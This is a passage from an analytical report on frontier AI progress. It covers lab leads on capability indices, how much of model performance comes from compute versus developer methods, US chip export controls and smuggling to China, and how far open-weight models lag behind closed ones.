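Small changes in the scores can also make a lead longer or shorter, because Epoch counts any higher score as a new leader. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points lower. With a slightly higher score, it would have interrupted OpenAI's latest run. In the July data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Epoch had refitted the index and Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points, so under the refitted index GPT-5.5 Pro's lead had ended in June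 after 47 days. The 90% interval for each model's score is about 11 or 12 points wide. GPT-4's lead also ended by only 0.3 points, so its true length could easily differ by a few months.

It is tempting to treat a lead as the time by which a lab moved the frontier. Suppose the leader reaches some level at date T, the first rival reaches it at date R, and the rival would have reached it at date T₀ if the leader had not existed. Then

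time shift = T₀ − T = (R − T) + (T₀ − R).

Anyone can look up the first bracket, the lead, but nobody can observe the second, the help that the rival got from the leader. If the rival learned nothing from the leader, the help is zero and the time shift equals the lead. The time shift can be shorter than the lead if the leader slowed the rival down, for instance by hiring its researchers or buying chips it needed. A lead is an upper limit on a lab's effect only when the rival did not learn from the leader. If the rival did learn, the effect may be much larger than the lead. Gopher came seven months after GPT-3 was published, but on Cottier's estimate DeepMind would have needed 13 months without GPT-3, so the lead is just over half of the effect.

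OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, but rivals could still learn from it. They could use it every day, see which abilities were possible, train their own models on its answers and hire people who had built it. The model that overtook it came from Anthropic, whose founders included several of the people behind GPT-3. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would probably not have existed, at least in the same form, so 352 days is not an upper limit on OpenAI's overall effect. For the release of GPT-4 alone, about a year is a reasonable starting estimate of how much earlier that level of ability arrived. We can infer little from this about today's frontier, because much of the jump seems to have faded.

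The short leads since 2024 are just as ambiguous. Leads will be short if several labs would each reach the next level on their own within two months, but also if one lab makes the discoveries and the others copy them within two months. Losing the leader would hardly slow progress at the frontier in the first case, but might slow it a great deal in the second.

### How much of a model's performance comes from its lab?

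One way to look for a lab's own contribution is to compare models from different labs that used the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and adjusted the scores for guessing. With y for a model's adjusted score and c for its training compute, their equation is

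ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ c + (period effect) + (developer effect) + (remainder).

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effect captures improvements that all developers shared, and the developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others of the same size and date. The remainder is specific to each model. Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Any other effect can then be expressed as the amount of extra compute that would have done the same:

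compute factor = 10^(effect / β).

The last period's effect was 0.69, which means a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model of late 2024 and early 2025.

Microsoft and Nvidia appeared to get about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Differences between developers accounted for 14 to 18% of the variation in scores, and for up to 34% in some smaller samples. Within a single company, after allowing for date and size, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

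At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best model in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute did not dominate for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The table splits both changes into their parts, in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
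|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods that all developers shared | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The total for the best models differs slightly from the sum because of rounding. Mertens and colleagues conclude that "secret sauce" mainly helps companies make small, cheap models, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

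### Testing the 80 to 90%

The frontier result depends on how much compute the best models used, and OpenAI has not published that number for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released later. If the true figure was a tenth as large, compute would account for 2.1 of the change instead of 2.9. The puzzling −1.3 for GPT-4.5 would also shrink to −0.5, because overestimating a model's compute makes it look less efficient than it is.

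They repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, using DeepSeek V3 as the best model, and again found that compute contributed most. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 operations, about 19 times the 3.3 × 10^24 that Epoch AI lists, probably because their formula multiplies the amount of training text by all of a model's parameters, while V3 uses only about one in 18 of them for each word. With Epoch's number and the same β, compute would account for 0.5 of the 1.8 rise from Llama 2 to V3, instead of 1.5. The same error would make DeepSeek's methods look worse than they are.

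Compute also had a weaker effect among large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, β fell to 0.47. At that rate, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 gained between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. That is still most of the gain, so scale was probably the biggest single factor in this period, but its share is much less certain than "80 to 90%" suggests.

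The estimates for individual labs are weaker still. OpenAI's developer effect corresponds to a factor of about 10 over small developers, but its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to about 550. The results for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain. OpenAI used its compute about twice as efficiently as Meta in the full sample, but about 31 times as efficiently among large models alone. These estimates are too uncertain for a policymaker to judge what the world would lose without OpenAI's methods.

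A developer effect is the average difference that remains after adjusting for size and date. It is also not a causal effect, and it may have little to do with inventions. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it briefly, and the compute in the regression seems to cover only the retraining. Some of the 61-fold advantage may therefore come from distillation or from compute used for another model.

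Conversely, if every lab adopts a method, the regression counts it as shared progress, so Google gets no credit for the transformer. The data also end in March 2025, and they exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, whose compute use when answering was unknown. When Mertens and colleagues added these models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor.

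Even with perfect data, a large role for scale would not show that labs are replaceable, because each lab decides how much to spend on compute. If somebody had run this regression in 2020, it would have attributed most of GPT-3's advantage to scale and little to OpenAI. Yet by Cottier's account, Google could have paid for the same training run and had not chosen to, so the advantage depended on OpenAI's decision to spend the money, which the regression has no term for.

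Good methods also attract money for compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Customers and investors probably would not have paid for this if its models had been poor. Suppose a lab invents something that triples efficiency, and its success attracts enough money for ten times the compute. In the regression, the factor of 3 is credited to the lab and the factor of 10 to scale. Without the lab, the frontier might have lost the full factor of 30, or much less if the investors had funded a rival instead. The size of the loss depends on the rivals, and it cannot be estimated from a regression that compares models of equal compute.

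### One lab's weight when AI does the research

A lab could become harder to replace if its own models speed up its research. METR's assessment, which put the speed-up at Anthropic at about twofold (1.3 to 3) and attributed most of it to AI, suggests that this may have begun. Suppose Anthropic really did advance m times as fast as its rivals. Each month its lead would grow by

(m − 1) months of the rivals' progress.

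If m = 2, a lab that starts level with its competitors is a year ahead after one year. If m = 1.3, it is less than four months ahead, and if m = 3, it is two years ahead.

But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its estimate is not a value for m. OpenAI and Google also use AI in their research, and if they have sped up equally, m is 1 and no lab gains on the others. The frontier would then move faster, but losing Anthropic would set it back by no more months than before. To estimate m, METR would have to study several labs the same way.

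Public scores put Anthropic's best model about three weeks ahead of its nearest rival in June 2026 and about four months ahead in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, so some of the gap may have closed. Two comparisons five months apart are only weak evidence that Anthropic's lead is growing, especially since the uncertainty in each score is larger than the gap.

Greater spending does not obviously explain such a gap. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If all of it went into training, Anthropic would gain a factor of 4/3 on OpenAI each year. On a trend where effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, that is worth

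log(4/3) / log 13 = 0.11 years,

or a little over a month. The calculation is rough, because both companies also use their chips to serve customers and may be changing how they divide them.

AI-driven research could also change how much rivals learn. They can read a paper or try out a released model, but they cannot use a model that Anthropic keeps for its own researchers. If more progress comes from such models, leads should grow longer and followers should get less help, at least until the models are released. The length of a lead would then be a better guide to what one lab contributes than it was when rivals could read about GPT-3 in OpenAI's paper.

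## Export controls and Chinese AI

In October 2022, the US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, which made it much harder for Chinese labs to buy them. The restrictions are the closest thing AI has to a natural experiment on computing power, because they limited one country's chip supply while its researchers could still read the same papers as everyone else. The controls slow Chinese AI only if they leave Chinese labs with less compute than they would otherwise have had, and if that shortage makes their models worse or later. The evidence for the shortage is much stronger than the evidence for its effect on the models.

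### The rules and the ways around them

US policy on chip exports to China has changed about once a year, and some changes have loosened it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes most of the changes up to 2025.

| Date | Change | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced AI chips and the tools for making them | Nvidia sells slightly altered chips, the A800 and H800 |
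| October 2023 | US restricts those chips too | Nvidia designs the weaker H20, and smuggling grows |
| April 2025 | US requires a license for the H20, then relents in July | Smuggling, which may have continued because China itself then limited H20 imports |
| December 2025 | US announces that it will allow sales of the stronger H200 | None needed |
| November 2026 | US requires licenses for Chinese use of large amounts of compute in overseas data centers | Smuggling and Chinese-made chips |

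The first rule failed because it covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips, as Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explains in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed within one of the limits, but Nvidia slowed the links on finished A100 chips by blowing tiny fuses inside them and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Both were so close to the originals that hardly anyone bothered to smuggle those. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. The real shortage therefore began about a year after October 2022, the date most people use, so before-and-after comparisons around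 that date will tend to underestimate the controls' effect.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad without importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that these rentals were uncapped, even for Nvidia's newest chips, and that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much China rented. A rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule also adds license requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, that smugglers are likely to use.

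### Did the controls cut China's computing power?

Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. By the narrower count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which probably amounted to another 3%.

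Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first started from indictments and press reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two methods, Epoch estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute. The interval is wide mainly because investigators may be detecting anywhere from a tenth of the smuggling to most of it.

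Later evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman say in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is almost nine times the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports for Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

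Smuggling weakens the controls, but it is also a sign that they limit China's supply of chips. Dealers seem to have charged well above the manufacturer's price, perhaps one and a half to two times as much, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could get enough chips legally. Smuggling was also rare while the H800 was legal, and Epoch estimates that it reached 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

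*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research center, uses a difference-in-differences design to measure the effect on trade, comparing exports of restricted products to China with other combinations of product and destination from 2017 to 2024. American exports of chips to China fell by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, and those from the European Union more than doubled. Chinese chipmakers seem to have switched away from American suppliers, and some may have been stocking up before the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls. The 21% measures the dollar value of shipments from the United States under broad customs categories that include ordinary chips, and most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the figure is not an estimate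 of lost computing power.

US export controls caused only part of China's chip shortage. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might have bought far fewer chips even without the controls. The Chinese government's own limits on the H20 chip also reduced supply. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

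Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is under 4% of Nvidia's output, which will be equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Export controls hold Huawei back in two ways. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so Nvidia can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory beside a processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. About a third of the 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower kind. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

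Estimates of Huawei's chip production are uncertain. The US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch estimates 800,000. Many of those chips contained processors made by Taiwan's TSMC, so part of Huawei's apparent success came from another leak in the export controls.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much policy could still change the ratio of all compute in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It estimates that strictly enforcing rules against smuggling and remote access and ending H200 sales would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. The alternative is a deal that lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies. By 2030, the ratio also depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

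| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Rhodium considers a muddled compromise between the two policies most likely. If the gap doubled, leaving Chinese labs with half the compute for training but equally good methods, they would reach each level of capability only a little over three months later, assuming effective compute grows thirteenfold a year.

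### What China might have built without controls

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The simplest alternative history is therefore that Chinese firms kept buying from Nvidia. CSIS notes that the leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centers as their American rivals before October 2022, and thinks that without the controls China might even be ahead in AI by now. That is possible, but it assumes Chinese spending would have kept pace with the enormous American build-out that followed.

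A more ambitious counterfactual starts in 2019. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine that year if the United States had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. In that scenario, SMIC would have bought more machines, the Chinese government would have invested heavily, and SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The sale was in fact blocked, but each later step is less certain. Samsung and Intel have had these machines for years and still trail TSMC, so the machines alone would not have guaranteed SMIC second place.

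The controls also affected American labs. Nvidia could sell every chip that TSMC made for it, CSIS argues, so chips that did not go to China went mostly to the United States. Suppose that without controls China's share of the world's compute since 2022 had been 20% instead of 10%, all at American expense. The American share would have been 62% instead of 72%. If training runs shrank and grew in proportion, the controls would have set Chinese labs back by a little over three months and brought American labs forward by

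log(72/62) / log 13 = 0.06 years,

or about three weeks. The 20% is only an assumption. Still, the calculation shows why a policy can matter a good deal for China's frontier and very little for the world's. If TSMC could have met the extra Chinese demand by making more chips, the American gain would be smaller still.

### Two measures of the gap

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps of four to 14 months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and Alibaba passed it with a Qwen3 model in July. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was still two points short of it in December. In June 2026, the best Chinese model was still 8.9 points behind Claude Fable 5, or about seven and a half months at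 a pace of 14 points a year.

Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2026, by contrast, concluded that the gap had effectively closed. Its main comparison uses ratings from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If one model's rating is d points higher, the chance that a voter prefers it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If the best American model had a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese model 1,460, voters would prefer the American model 56% of the time. The Chinese model's rating would be only 2.7% lower, but that percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the difference to 1.6% without changing any votes. If the top rating were rising by 80 points a year, the same 40 points would equal six months of progress, so Stanford and Epoch could both be right about the same pair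 of models.

Arena and the ECI also test different things. Many questions on Arena are easy enough for both models to answer well, and voters may not notice errors in answers to hard ones. The ECI includes difficult mathematics and programming, where the best models still differ. The Chinese model may be nearly as good for someone who wants a chatbot, but the lag in months is a better measure of when a given ability arrives.

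### What a stable gap can and cannot show

AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that chip controls "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality." The article had judged China's chip industry against an imagined history without controls, but it judged Chinese models against American ones. That comparison cannot settle the matter, because

effect of the controls = (lag with controls) − (lag without controls),

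and nobody observes the second lag. If Chinese labs would have been two months behind without the controls, the effect is five months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, there is no effect. The measured gap is the same in both cases.

To stay seven months behind, Chinese labs had to speed up as much as American ones did, which they could do partly by learning from the labs ahead of them. Seven months equaled about 3.5 points on the ECI when the frontier rose 6 points a year, and it equals about 8 points at the recent pace.

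Export bans affect AI training with a delay, because chips last for years and labs can go on using the ones they bought before a ban. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The success of V3, and of R1, which DeepSeek built on it, is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was weak, but little evidence about the stricter rule that followed.

If American labs have seven times the compute and both sides use equally good methods, Chinese labs should be about nine months behind on the thirteenfold annual trend. Epoch measures a lag of seven months, so the compute shortage is large enough to explain all of it. This is a rough check, and the agreement may be partly luck, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much its best lab can use for one model.

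Individual models fit this pattern less well. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, took about 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, from that July, took about 33 times as many. By the same conversion, Qwen3-Max should have been more than a year behind Grok 4, yet it scored only two points lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 used about four times as much compute as Qwen3-Max and scored nearly five points higher. Epoch marks all three compute figures as speculative, but xAI seems to have gained little from its extra compute. AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, many of them in data centers that state-owned firms manage badly. China could still have a shortage if the idle chips are scattered among companies that cannot train a large model, but the reports are a reason to doubt that every chip China lacks would have been put to use.

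A chip shortage may hurt a lab more after it has finished training a model. DeepSeek stopped accepting new users for a time in early 2025, probably because it could not serve them all. Losing customers leaves a lab with less revenue to fund its next model, and the effect would show up in ECI scores only later.

On this evidence, the controls have probably kept Chinese models a few months further behind than they would otherwise have been. The prices that Chinese buyers paid for smuggled chips make it unlikely that the controls had no effect. A delay of more than a year also seems unlikely, because it would mean that without the controls, Chinese labs would now be well ahead of American ones.

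### The delays of November 2026

The most direct reports of delays to Chinese models appeared in November 2026. They involve two causes, the rule on overseas data centers and a campaign by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop distillation, which is the training of a model on the answers of a more capable one. The two are easy to confuse, but the campaign is a decision by companies, not an export control.

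Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month, but the release was delayed. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so it can explain little of that delay. The same person expected the rule to delay the release further, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

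Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Even then, its progress would not necessarily slow by half, because each release may be a bigger improvement. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs like one with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the delay to GLM-5.5 will set Chinese users back less than its length suggests.

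Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months and cites both the export controls and the crackdown on distillation as causes. Nine months would be well within the range that Epoch has measured since 2023. If the lag does grow in 2027, attributing all of the growth to chips would overstate the effect of the controls. The same analysis could understate their effect in earlier years, when learning from American models may have hidden part of the harm from the chip shortage.

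How much Chinese labs relied on distillation is uncertain. CSIS considers the evidence against DeepSeek quite strong, because DeepSeek's early models often said they were ChatGPT when users asked. But the web already contained a lot of ChatGPT's text, and a model could have learned this from it. A delay that began when American labs tightened their safeguards is better evidence of distillation, though in Z.ai's case the account of the delay comes from one anonymous person.

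An older report, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, reports that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed training of its next model. The food-delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Training on Chinese hardware may therefore be possible but slow to get working, in which case much of the delay would not recur.

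### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more inventive?

Some critics think the controls backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls may have accelerated Chinese AI. Engineers who cannot get more chips have to find better ways to use the ones they have.

The famous evidence is the cost of training DeepSeek-V3:

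2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek stated clearly that its reported training cost covered only the final run. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and serving users. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the reported training cost. DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with the largest American labs.

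The controls influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. Many of their methods reduce the traffic between chips, which the H800's slower links made more important. With better chips, the engineers might have solved other problems instead. Allen thinks that firms everywhere were already looking for efficiency, because any lab can use the savings to build a better model, and that DeepSeek's results continued an existing trend. High-Flyer was working on efficient computing before the controls existed, and by mid-2022 it owned more than 10,000 A100s.

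Epoch's figures cast some doubt on that last point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 after training that took about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Nine months later, an updated DeepSeek V3 scored 136.5 with about an eighth as much compute. If the compute needed for a fixed level halves every eight months, matching Sonnet should still have taken a little under half of Sonnet's compute. The estimate for Sonnet is speculative, and V3 learned partly from the output of a reasoning model, but DeepSeek looks more efficient than the average trend would predict. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 139.6 with 4.9 × 10^24 operations. So a lab with plenty of chips could be about as efficient, although OpenAI had had months to read DeepSeek's papers by then.

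Even if scarcity did spur DeepSeek on, that is not enough for the controls to have backfired. If they cut a lab's compute by a factor k and the pressure leads it to methods that are e times as efficient as those it would otherwise have found, its effective compute changes by

e / k.

The controls help the lab only if scarcity raises its efficiency by a larger factor than the controls reduce its computing power. Liang has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. By that estimate, scarcity would have to more than double the lab's efficiency for the lab to benefit. Narrowing the gap with American labs would require an even larger gain, because DeepSeek published its methods and American labs could use them on many more chips.

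### What studies of firms and programmers measure

Economists have found better-controlled evidence that restrictions can stimulate innovation. In 2007 the US government restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. A draft of the rule had listed 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

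The affected firms bought 89.5% less of the controlled goods from the United States, by value. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many patent applications in the relevant technologies. The dropped products are a better comparison group than most, but officials did not choose them at random. They considered military usefulness, the volume of American exports and whether China could buy the product elsewhere.

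Research spending measures effort and patent applications measure ideas that a firm thinks worth protecting, so neither shows that the firms made better products than they would have with the American parts. A company that has to spend 50% more on research to replace something it used to buy may just have higher costs. The increase among suppliers is more worrying for supporters of controls, because it suggests that a ban can help build the industry it is meant to hold back.

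*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines companies on the Entity List, which need a license to buy almost anything from the United States. After listing, their revenue fell by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, compared with similar firms. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the firms shrank but did not generally fail. Some may have moved business to new, unlisted companies, which the data would record as a loss.

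These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because a firm can shrink and still file more patents. Albertson and colleagues also cite several studies in which listed firms became more innovative, partly as measured by research intensity, which is usually research spending divided by revenue. If revenue falls by 58%, research intensity becomes 2.4 times as high (1/0.42) even if research spending stays the same.

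The study closest to AI examines open-source software. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often programmers on the website GitHub copied projects related to language models around four American policy announcements. Copies by programmers assigned to China rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. Copies by programmers assigned to the United States rose by 0.012 per project per week.

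Jin and colleagues inferred the country of activity from the time of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese and the rest as American. If those hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's own records are, the Chinese group also includes the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. One of the four events they studied, the CHIPS and Science Act, mainly subsidized American chipmaking rather than restricting exports. The baseline for the controls of 7 October 2022 is the week before, which was a national holiday in China, so activity would have risen afterward even without the controls. The five weeks after the December 2024 rule include the release of DeepSeek-V3. The paper also compares these projects with software unrelated to language models, which should remove much of the holiday effect but not the effect of a popular new model.

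The paper also reports that China gained on the United States in the number of papers about using less compute. But it compares raw counts, so it would show a gain even if Chinese researchers had just published more about AI in general. Copying a project is a sign of interest, but it takes a few seconds, and most copies never lead to a better model.

These studies make it quite plausible that restrictions redirect Chinese effort toward substitutes, but none of them measures frontier capability, so they cannot show whether China's best model is better or worse as a result.

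### Chips made in China

The backfire argument is more convincing for chips than for models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a market they could not have won against Nvidia, and that selling to China would keep it dependent. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, replies that Beijing has been investing heavily in chips since 2014, long before the controls. The controls therefore did not start that policy, but they may still have made Chinese companies much more willing to buy Huawei's chips.

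In Rhodium Group's scenarios, if Chinese chip production grows slowly, the United States has a 17-fold lead in 2030 under strict enforcement and a 5-fold lead under the rental deal. If production grows fast, the lead under strict enforcement is also 5-fold. So if strict enforcement itself caused the fast growth, the United States would have the same lead as it would under the rental deal with slow growth.

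Huawei's shortage of memory chips makes such rapid growth unlikely before 2028, regardless of demand, but it is harder to rule out by 2030. If it happens, the controls could have held Chinese labs back for several years while leaving China with a stronger chip industry than it would have built without them.

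## Open-weight releases

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the parameters, or weights, of many of their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and train it further, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that stay on servers they control. American controls may be one reason the four companies publish weights, since nobody can cut off access to a model that Chinese companies run themselves.

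Publishing weights could affect AI progress in three ways. Followers may catch up sooner because they can build on a finished model instead of paying to train one. Researchers outside the labs may discover more because they can look inside the model and alter it. The frontier may also advance faster if leading labs copy published ideas or hurry because a cheap rival threatens their income.

Each of these effects needs different evidence. To show that followers gained, researchers would compare a lab that started building on someone else's weights with a similar lab that did not. For outside research, they would look for results that nobody could have got through a paid service and that others later used. For the frontier, the best evidence would be a leading lab's plans from just before and just after a release. Download counts show only that people were interested in a release.

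### How far behind are open models?

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of three months behind the frontier since January 2023, and about 7 points lower on the ECI. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. These figures don't seem to fit together. On a line that rises 15 points a year, 8 points equals

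8 / 15 = 0.53 years,

or a little over six months.

The 8 points are the difference between the frontier score and the best open model's score on the same day, and the four months are how long ago the frontier had the score that the best open model has now. If the frontier score rose at a constant rate, the two measures would agree.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch defines catching up. It recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably still behind can pass that test. When Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months, which agrees with the 8 points.

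Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the strict and lenient tests differ. In the May edition of the index it scored 151.6, the highest of any open model, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by the strict test Kimi K2.6 was at least six months behind in late May. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead is under two points, less than the uncertainty in either score, so under the lenient test the two models may count as level and the lag would be measured from a later model.

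The gaps can also differ because the frontier moves in steps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example using a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The horizontal gap looked small because the top score had only just jumped, and it would grow each month until an open model reached 60.

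Epoch warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed labs don't release some of their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

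None of these numbers measures the effect of publishing weights. DeepSeek would have been just as far behind OpenAI if it had kept R1 secret. The lag also depends on which labs choose to publish. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026. Releasing its weights would have cut the gap between open and closed models to about 4 points without improving any lab's best model.

### LLaMA

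Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) recounts that Meta meant to give the weights only to approved researchers and officials, but that somebody leaked them on 3 March. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. On 18 July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

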